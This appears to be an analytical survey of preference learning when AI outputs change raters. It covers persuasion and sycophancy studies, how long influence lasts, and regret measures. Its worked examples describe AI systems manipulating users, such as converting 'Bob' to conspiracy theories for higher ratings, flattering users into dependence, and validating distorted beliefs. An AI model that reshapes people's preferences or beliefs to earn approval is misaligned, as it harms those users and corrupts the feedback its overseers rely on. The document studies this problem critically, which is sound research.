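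The same researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief. Choosing the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies increased the effect on beliefs by 2.3 points in two open-weight models and by 0.6 in commercial ones. This shows that a learner can become more influential when its reward depends on how much it changes beliefs. Ordinary preference training rewards approval instead, so it may not favor the same replies.

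Newer models are even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments on 6,923 people. Relative to a neutral chat, AI shifted agreement on ten policy questions by about 14 points, while elite competitive debaters shifted it by 8. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence.

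All these models were instructed to persuade, but writing assistants can influence people without arguing. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* gave people slanted autocomplete suggestions while they wrote about questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most hadn't noticed the slant, and warning them about it before or after made no difference. Attitudes were surveyed straight after the task, so the results can't show how long the effect lasts. Researchers running similar experiments were already asking that question, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

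For preference learning, users' trust in the assistant may matter more than their political opinions, because a user who trusts it more may approve of its next answer more readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that one interaction with a sycophantic model, one that tends to affirm whatever the user thinks, increased people's trust in its competence and its integrity.

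Some studies find little change in users' attitudes. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a little over 200 people discussed self-driving cars with agents that differed in how friendly they were and whether they adapted to the user's stance. Attitudes to the cars didn't change significantly on average, and most individuals shifted by one point or not at all. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* found that general attitudes towards chatbots stayed largely stable over five days of friendly conversation. An everyday assistant is probably more like these agents than like a model instructed to persuade, so the persuasion figures are best read as estimates of how persuasive a model can be when given that instruction.

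### What is left weeks or months later

In two smaller studies, the effects had not faded after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of various acts on a 9-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and others with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later.

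One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second measurement anyway, and the acts in the neutral condition had first ratings nearer the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this tendency as the explanation, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

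The other study, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), had 400 participants. A reflective dialogue with an AI raised intellectual humility moderately relative to a control group, and the difference was almost the same 14 days later.

The two political studies waited longer:

| Study | What changed | Delay | Share of the immediate effect remaining |
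|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | moral judgments | 2 weeks | all |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | intellectual humility | 2 weeks | all |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | political attitudes | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | donations | about 4.5 months | none detectable |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | political attitudes | 5–10 months | 14% |

The last row comes from 2,782 people, half of whom answered ten months or more after their conversation. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

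In Arora's model of fading memory, an impression loses a fixed share of its strength with each interaction. The two political results don't fit that pattern if we read them as points on a single curve. An effect that loses about 60% of its strength every month would fall to around 1% after five months and less than 0.1% after ten. Even the low end of the confidence interval, 0.4 points, is 3% of the original effect. This comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different models and issues.

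The average can also hide differences between people. Everyone may have kept about a seventh of the effect, or one person in seven may have kept all of it while the rest kept none. The guarantees would be much weaker in the second case, because some raters' first impressions would never fade.

### Does the same output keep producing the same reaction?

The faster $\sqrt{T}$ rates require stationary reactions. The best evidence on whether reactions are stationary comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). For three weeks, most of the study's 1,364 participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group used none.

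Each group's AI kept the same style throughout and started every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. People still felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling rose faster with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. Other reactions, such as mood and certainty after a conversation, stayed flat or declined slightly, so whether reactions look stationary depends on what the developer asks users. The growth in feeling understood doesn't strictly rule out stationarity, since a rater with a memory longer than three weeks could react to the whole history by a fixed rule.

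The rater in the earlier sections approved less of every answer after a flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, kept rating the sycophantic AI as more understanding and more helpful than the alternatives. By the end, they had become nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though this measure was exploratory. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that getting a friend or relative to understand them would take more effort.

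The flattery example depends most on how much someone who is used to flattery approves of a candid answer. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure this, because they did not move people from the sycophantic AI to a candid one after the three weeks. It is therefore unclear whether flattery lowers later approval of candour, as the example assumes.

Reactions also depend on what people believe about the source. When Glickman and Sharot presented their network's answers as another person's, participants ended up calling 55% of arrays sad instead of 61%. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar effect for political arguments. So if a news story changes how much people trust AI companies, an unchanged model may get different reactions the following week, which would violate stationarity.

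### Changed preferences and changed answers

A rater's choices can change for several reasons that can't be told apart from the record of choices alone. Suppose a rater who used to pick brief answers now picks long ones. The rater may have come to prefer long answers, or may have the same taste but now understand the question as asking for thoroughness. The long answers may also contain false claims that the rater believes, or the rater may be tired and just pick whichever answer looks like it took more work.

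If the learner's past outputs caused the change, the policy-regret theorems apply whichever explanation is right, because the theorems use only the reported loss. But the remedy depends on the explanation. A clearer question helps if the rater misunderstood, fact-checking helps if the rater was deceived, and rest helps if the rater was tired, but none of these reverses a real change of taste.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) show in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* how far people's answers can move while the underlying reward stays fixed. They taught participants the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, which can be judged by the points collected or by how close the moves come to the best possible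 play. The paper calls the second standard "regret", but it describes the vehicle's moves, not the learner's performance. The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard or the other.

- Displaying the relevant number beside each path significantly shifted choices towards that standard. The two groups had 39 and 43 people, against 42 controls.
- Training people to apply one standard also worked, with ten people per group.
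- Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. These groups had nine people each.

The scoring rules were the same for everyone, so the interventions changed how people used a known reward to make a choice. If a developer updates the model and the labelling interface in the same month, a shift in the labels could come from either change. Raters might also pick up a standard from the model's own outputs, for example if those outputs emphasize quick results, but these experiments didn't test that.

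In a follow-up by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, participants learned a standard in one game and applied it in another. Training in points carried over, but training in decision quality, which is harder to calculate, did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, and participants trained in decision quality did report more trouble focusing, but the study didn't vary fatigue directly. The researchers also cite earlier work in which annotators who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted.

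In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether many labels express a preference at all. They searched two datasets of human feedback for pairs of very similar items that the same annotator had scored on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

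Tests support both that inconsistency and its direction. In the second dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The interpretation is less secure, because Ghafouri and colleagues relied largely on the content when they classified 25 of 44 conflicting ratings of identical content as "non-attitudes", or answers with no opinion behind them. They classified only ratings that already conflicted, so the result doesn't show that more than half of all labels are non-attitudes. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

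This inconsistency can hide drift or be mistaken for it. The 44 conflicting ratings differed by 35 points on average even though nobody tried to influence the annotators, so a before-and-after change in one rater is weak evidence that the learner caused it. Randomised experiments avoid the problem because the control group's ratings are just as noisy.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions make raters favour emotionally validating answers. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer. If unstrained raters are evenly split, that answer wins 53% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.12 higher than the alternative's. With $\eta = 10$ in the reweighting formula from the first section, the odds of the model giving it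 rather than the alternative more than triple. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this error, because it is always in the same direction.

The arithmetic is correct, but its inputs are invented. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their five predictions still need to be tested. One prediction is that the more distressing content raters see, the more they like validating answers. Only companies' internal records could be used to check this. Such a shift would be exogenous drift if pay and schedules caused the strain, and learner-induced drift if the model's own outputs caused it.

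Participants in the persuasion experiments may have been deceived, so some of the attitude change may rest on false beliefs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues fact-checked the conversations in their experiments and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims and participants' sense that their conversation partner had made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. To find out how much of the attitude change depends on false beliefs, researchers would have to correct the errors and ask participants for their views again.

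Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. That is reasonable, but people may express changed views for months without acting differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 randomly assigned combinations of model and conversation type, and found that the size of a combination's effect on attitudes didn't predict the size of its effect on behaviour.

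### Can a developer insulate the raters?

If raters react to the learner, a developer could try to collect labels that can't depend on the learner's earlier outputs. There are three obvious ways to do this, and each makes the training signal closer to oblivious.

*Fresh annotators* judge one item each and then leave, so none of them has a history with the learner's outputs in that task. But they come from a public that already uses such models. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so recruits with no exposure to AI text are probably rare. Seeing a model's outputs without using the model can also shift people's judgments. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of them white men. Afterwards, participants were more likely to choose a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager.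 A control group that saw abstract patterns didn't change. New annotators may also work under the same conditions as the old ones, and any bias from strain would then return.

Even annotators who have never used the model would not represent its regular users, who will talk to it every day. In the flattery example, raters with no history prefer flattery, so a developer who asked only them would train the model to flatter and lose the approval of regular users. Real people's first impressions may also favour flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with each of their three AIs, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

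The current learner can't affect *offline labels*, though earlier models may have, and these labels don't show how people would react to the new model. When the developer collects a new log after release, the feedback loop starts again, but it runs once per release instead of once per round.

*A frozen AI judge* has fixed weights and doesn't get tired. If each judgment starts from a blank context, its memory bound is zero. But its standards still come from people, and training can exaggerate their errors. Glickman and Sharot's network amplified a bias of 3 percentage points in its training labels to 15. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called *every* array sad, because the bias was the only pattern to learn. Labels as inconsistent as those Ghafouri and colleagues found might have a similar effect on an AI judge, although Glickman and Sharot's network was a small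 image classifier. A frozen judge also keeps the standards of its training date while the public's change, and updating it requires new judgments from people who have been using the model.

All three methods keep the learner from influencing the training labels, but it can still influence users. Their preferences can drift while the model has low regret according to insulated raters, because the drift no longer appears in the data.

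### Which memory bound does the evidence support?

The evidence doesn't support any finite memory bound. The longest follow-up, at ten months, still detected an effect, so it gives only a lower limit on how long effects last. For someone who talks to an assistant 20 times a day, ten months is about 6,000 interactions, which is too long a memory for mini-batching to give a useful guarantee within a year. The effect came from a short series of conversations at most, and months of daily use might produce a longer-lasting one.

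A developer willing to ignore small effects could assume a shorter memory. Roughly 4 points of GPT-4o's 10-point effect on political attitudes remained after a month, and about 2 points of the newer models' 13-point effect remained after ten months. If approval of answers behaved like political attitudes, assuming a memory of one month would leave an error of around 0.04 per round, and assuming ten months would leave around 0.02. It is very uncertain whether approval does behave this way, and the effects of many conversations might add up.

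Paid annotators may remember for less time, but even within a single session, the effects of earlier outputs can last for many trials. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, the drift grew by about 2 percentage points per block over six blocks. A rater who reacted only to the last block's worth of outputs would have stopped drifting after about one block. So if the participants reacted by a fixed rule, their memory must have covered a good part of the 300 trials.

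Malik and colleagues proved that a learner needs some upper bound on memory in advance, and a developer could estimate one with a crossover trial. The developer would randomly assign users to a flattering or a candid assistant for several months, then move everyone to the same assistant and track approval in both groups until it matched. The time this took would estimate how long the first assistant's influence lasts. Exogenous drift would largely cancel out because it affects both groups.

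## Is low policy regret the right goal if a model can change what people want?

The guarantees in the previous sections take the loss as given, and in preference learning the loss has usually been the rater's disapproval at the time of rating. Policy regret is then open to a serious objection, because it compares the learner with whatever behaviour would have earned the most approval once people had reacted to it. If some behaviour makes people easier to please, it may be the best comparator, and a learner that does not change people will then have high policy regret. The flattery example avoided this problem because flattery made the rater harder to please.

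### A learner that leaves Bob alone

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* studies the problem with *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes*, or DR-MDPs. A DR-MDP adds a set of *cognitive states* to an ordinary Markov decision process. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects how a person rates the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$. An action can change both the outside world $s$ and the person:

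$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist by the next round, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates the two actions as follows. (The ratings for doing nothing come from a second example that the paper describes as mathematically identical.)

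| Bob's current state | Rating of doing nothing | Rating of conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the reward in each round is his rating at the time. A learner that always leaves him alone earns $10T$ over $T$ rounds. One that always shows him conspiracy theories loses 100 in the first round and earns 100 in each later one, for a total of $100T-200$. From the third round on, that is the larger total, and the policy regret of leaving Bob alone is

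$$(100T-200)-10T = 90T-200,$$

which is linear. The older measures give different verdicts over 1,000 rounds:

| Behaviour | Total rating | External regret | Dynamic regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave Bob alone | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 89,800 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | 99,800 | 0 | 110 | 0 |

External regret can't tell the two behaviours apart, and dynamic regret slightly favours leaving Bob alone. Only policy regret counts heavily against it.

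A learner with a good guarantee would therefore have to convert Bob. His ratings depend only on the current action and the one before, so his memory bound is 1 and mini-batching applies. With his ratings rescaled to losses between 0 and 1, the regret bound for two actions and a million rounds is about 40,000. Every round in which the learner leaves Bob alone adds at least 0.45 to its regret, apart from a one-off reduction of 1. To stay within the bound, it must show him conspiracy theories in at least about 91% of rounds on average.

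Bob is a caricature, but Teng and colleagues found that short conversations can shift moral judgments for at least two weeks. The result also depends on converted Bob giving ratings of 100 while natural Bob never gives more than 10. If natural Bob also rated being left alone at 100, leaving him alone would earn $100T$, converting him would earn $100T-200$, and minimising policy regret would mean leaving him alone. The objection therefore applies only if people can be influenced and the influence makes them easier to satisfy.

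The paper proves a general version for people with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the best long-run average rating after the change is higher than any available without it, then maximising the ratings people give at the time leads to influence once the horizon is long enough. This is because the loss in ratings from changing someone occurs only once, while the gain recurs every round.

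Some influence has the opposite effect. The paper's example is clickbait, which earns more engagement at first but disillusions users, so they later rate everything lower. A learner chooses clickbait if it looks only one round ahead but avoids it if it looks further. Here, as in the flattery example, policy regret gives the right answer because the harm shows up in later ratings, whereas Bob's conversion never does.

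### Whose preferences should define the loss?

The obvious response is to stop using Bob's ratings at the time. For the same two behaviours over 1,000 rounds, other choices give these totals:

| Preferences that score every round | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the time | 10,000 | 99,800 |
| Bob's initial ones (natural) | 10,000 | −100,000 |
| Bob's final ones | 10,000 | 100,000 |
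| A privileged standard: natural Bob | 10,000 | −100,000 |
| A privileged standard: converted Bob | −100,000 | 100,000 |

Optimizing for *initial preferences* gives the answer most people would want for Bob, but only because he starts in his natural state. If he were a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected his preferences, the best behaviour under this objective would be to keep him one. If a chance event returned him to his natural state, the learner would convert him again over his current objections. The paper calls this *reward lock-in*. Collecting new labels from time to time may not help, because converted Bob would ask for the same thing again. A therapy chatbot trained on what a client wanted at the start could likewise keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

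Serving a person's initial preferences can even lead a learner to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates his life at −10 in every round. The assistant keeps pushing because it still serves his original ambition.

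Judging by *final preferences* has some appeal, because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But this standard lets the learner freely shape the preferences it will be judged by. Converting Bob counts as worthwhile even if there is only one round, since he will look back on it as worth 100 instead of 10. The paper likens ordinary RLHF to this standard, because annotators compare responses after reading them. A response that wins annotators over by flattering them or hiding information is therefore rated higher.

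A *privileged standard* avoids both problems if the developer picks the right one. The numbers alone can't show which one that is. In the paper's second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Her table is identical to Bob's, yet many people would side with energised Diana and with natural Bob. Any rule that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike, so the judgment has to come from outside the data. (Someone who puts more weight on autonomy might side with tired Diana.)

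One could still defend using ratings given at the time by arguing that, if they are right, Bob really is better off converted. That conclusion assumes that ratings from different rounds can be added up, and that 100 from converted Bob means as much as 100 from natural Bob. The paper points out that natural Bob might dispute the second assumption by objecting more strongly. Over 1,000 rounds, he would have to rate the first conspiracy theory below −89,900 to prevent his conversion. Converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in reply, and the two would keep escalating without end. The regret theorems prevent this by capping the loss in each round, but the cap favours converted Bob, because natural Bob can object only once before he is converted, and by the third round converted Bob's ratings outweigh that objection.

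### Eight objectives, none of them safe

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways to define what the AI should maximise. For Bob, who starts out natural, and Derek, who starts out with his ambition, they recommend the following:

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings at the time | convert | leave alone |
| Final preferences | convert | push, then stop in the last round |
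| Initial preferences | leave alone | push |
| Preferences the person would have had without the AI | leave alone | push |
| Ratings at the time, with no change to preferences allowed | leave alone | leave alone |
| Ratings at the time, looking one round ahead | leave alone | push |
| One privileged reward function | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | leave alone | leave alone |

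The fourth objective uses the same idea as the "natural" preference shifts in Carroll and colleagues' recommender simulation. The objective works for Bob but not for Derek, because Derek's preferences without the AI include the ambition that makes him miserable.

The last one, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

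$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{nothing}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

Among these policies, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. In terms of regret, the learner must have no regret against doing nothing, whichever of the person's possible selves evaluates the outcome. This protects Bob, but it also forbids nudging Diana, because her tired self objects. Doing nothing always meets this requirement, and when a person's possible selves disagree strongly, it may be the only policy that does. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a chatbot that someone has just asked a question.

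The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. It still expresses cautious optimism about finding acceptable compromises. People manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a changing friend to serve.

Making the rater part of the state, the earlier alternative to policy regret, doesn't solve the problem either. The learner can then predict how Bob will change, but the developer still has to decide who should score a round that begins with natural Bob and ends with converted Bob. If the score comes from Bob as he was when the round began, the objective is ratings at the time, and the learner converts him. The paper also proves that an ordinary decision process can represent any of the eight objectives, if necessary by storing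 the whole history in the state, so the proof gives no reason to prefer one over another.

### Policy regret with a different loss

A defender of policy regret can accept all of this. Policy regret compares histories, and the loss $f_t$ can score them by any standard, not only approval. If natural Bob's preferences define the loss, doing nothing has a loss of 0.45 in every round and a conspiracy theory has a loss of 1. Leaving Bob alone then has no policy regret, and always showing him conspiracy theories has a policy regret of $0.55\,T$. On this view, Bob's example is an objection to using approval as the loss, which would make external regret just as misguided.

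I find no flaw in that reply as far as it goes, but it has two costs.

The smaller problem is that some standards don't fit the theorems. The theorems let the loss in each round depend on past actions, but a loss based on final preferences also depends on later actions. The developer could assign the whole loss to the last round, but it would then depend on every earlier action, so no useful bound on the adversary's memory would hold.

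The larger problem is that the learner must observe or at least estimate the loss. Once Bob has changed, his feedback on a conspiracy theory is 100, and nobody in the conversation reports the −100 he would have given before.

### When feedback doesn't reveal the loss

In *partial monitoring*, a branch of online learning, the learner sees some feedback but not its loss. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed the classification of such problems with finitely many actions and outcomes. Depending on how the feedback relates to the loss, the best possible regret over $T$ rounds is zero, of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, of order $T^{2/3}$, or linear, which they call "hopeless".

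The simplest hopeless game in partial monitoring carries over to preference learning. Suppose a learner chooses between two styles of answer over $T$ rounds. One style meets the developer's standard and has a loss of 0, and the other has a loss of 1, but the user gives both a thumbs-up every time. The feedback is the same whichever style is the good one, so the learner chooses the first style in the same expected share $p$ of rounds in either case. Its expected regret is $(1-p)T$ if the first style is good and $pT$ if the second is, and one of these is at least $T/2$ however many rounds there are. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) and *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) find the same split between learnable and hopeless problems when losses are linear.

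A learner that gets no feedback from its usual actions can still achieve sublinear regret if another action reveals the truth, even at some loss. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a spam filter that finds out whether an email was spam only when it answers "don't know", which incurs a fixed loss $c$. If $c$ is above one half, regret of order $T^{2/3}$ is possible, and if $c$ is positive but no higher than one half, the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$. For an assistant, the revealing action might be to pay for a fact-check or to ask people who have never used the model. Their theorem assumes an oblivious adversary, so its positive results don't automatically cover raters who react to the learner. Its impossibility results do, because a rater who ignores the learner is a special case of one who may react.

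Real approval data seem to have this weakness in places. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed value judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

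In about 50 instances, users adopted and acted on elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs that the AI had validated. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. By contrast, users who sent personal messages drafted by the AI often regretted it immediately. So later feedback can reveal some harms, but it is least likely to reveal the kind that happened to Bob. These data are observational, so they can't establish that the AI changed what users approve of. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may simply like to defer.

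Going back to earlier labels is also difficult, because initial preferences may be hard to pin down. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. Although nobody was trying to influence them, people on average changed their answer to the same choice around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs.

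Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but that the two can't be told apart from choices alone. A developer who wants to use initial preferences as the loss would therefore need repeated labels, and probably also people's reasons for their choices.

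### Asking users for a better signal

Giving users a way to report the loss can make it observable. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose behaviour doesn't match their interests. A deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement, so it favours tempting items, even for users who would get more from another item. These users can steer the algorithm by refusing the tempting item, but each time they give up whatever enjoyment it would have given them.

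Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the user looks. Let the better item be worth $r_b$ to the user and the tempting one $r_a$. When other users' behaviour keeps the algorithm's default on the tempting item, the user will refuse it only if their planning horizon, counted in interactions, is longer than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}.$$

If the items are worth 1 and 0.8, the user must look more than five interactions ahead, and if they are worth 1 and 0.95, more than 20. Regret here means the reward that *users* lose through short-sightedness. Users who look far enough ahead have constant regret, while the others keep taking the tempting item.

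Shirali then adds a button that users can press, with a little effort, to signal a lack of interest. Suppose the items are worth 1 and 0.8, people spend twice as long on the tempting one, and the effort of pressing the button is equivalent to losing 0.1 in value. The required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The button helps because users can send the algorithm a signal that is separate from what they consume.

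The button wouldn't help Bob for long. Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that their interests stay fixed within a session. Natural Bob would press the button in the first round, but he would stop if the learner converted him anyway.

### Limiting the influence itself

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, as in education. They criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations. They also split preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The AI should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only with policies that satisfy five constraints, which they call *meta-preferences*:

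- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person is when they look back at the end.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast preferences move.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids making the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate, in expectation.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* favours keeping the person's options open when the AI is unsure what they want.

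Reflective endorsement alone would not protect Bob, because he would be looking back as a contented conspiracy theorist. Epistemic integrity would protect him if the theories are false, but it would not help someone whose tastes have changed without any factual error.

Bounded influence is the closest of the five to the theory of regret. It compares a policy $\pi$ with a baseline $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor:

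$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two preference states. The total $B$ is like a variation budget, but it counts only drift relative to the baseline, and it restricts the learner instead of describing the environment.

A developer could apply the same limits to the comparators in policy regret, although Kanwal and Tran don't propose this. Let natural Bob be 0 and converted Bob be 1, and let the baseline be leaving him alone. Showing him conspiracy theories in all 1,000 rounds would need a budget of about 1,000, so $B = 100$ rules out that policy as a comparator. A policy that converts him only for the last 100 rounds would still qualify, and would earn 8,800 more than leaving him alone. Setting $\delta_{\max}$ below 1 rules out that policy too.

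However, the formula can miss changes in preferences because it compares *average* preferences. A policy that tossed a coin to decide whether to push a user to the political left or right could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget.

Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a sketch, without experiments. They leave open how to set the limits, choose the baseline and measure distance, and they acknowledge that the AI can't observe preferences or beliefs directly. A baseline of no intervention also works badly for some people, such as those whose existing preferences come from addiction. They accept that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

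In practice, measuring a model's influence against a baseline would require a control group, which the model may also influence indirectly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population rather than a single user, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with social ties and a changing environment. If norms spread between people, a model that changes its users may also change their friends who never use it, and comparing the two groups would then understate its influence.
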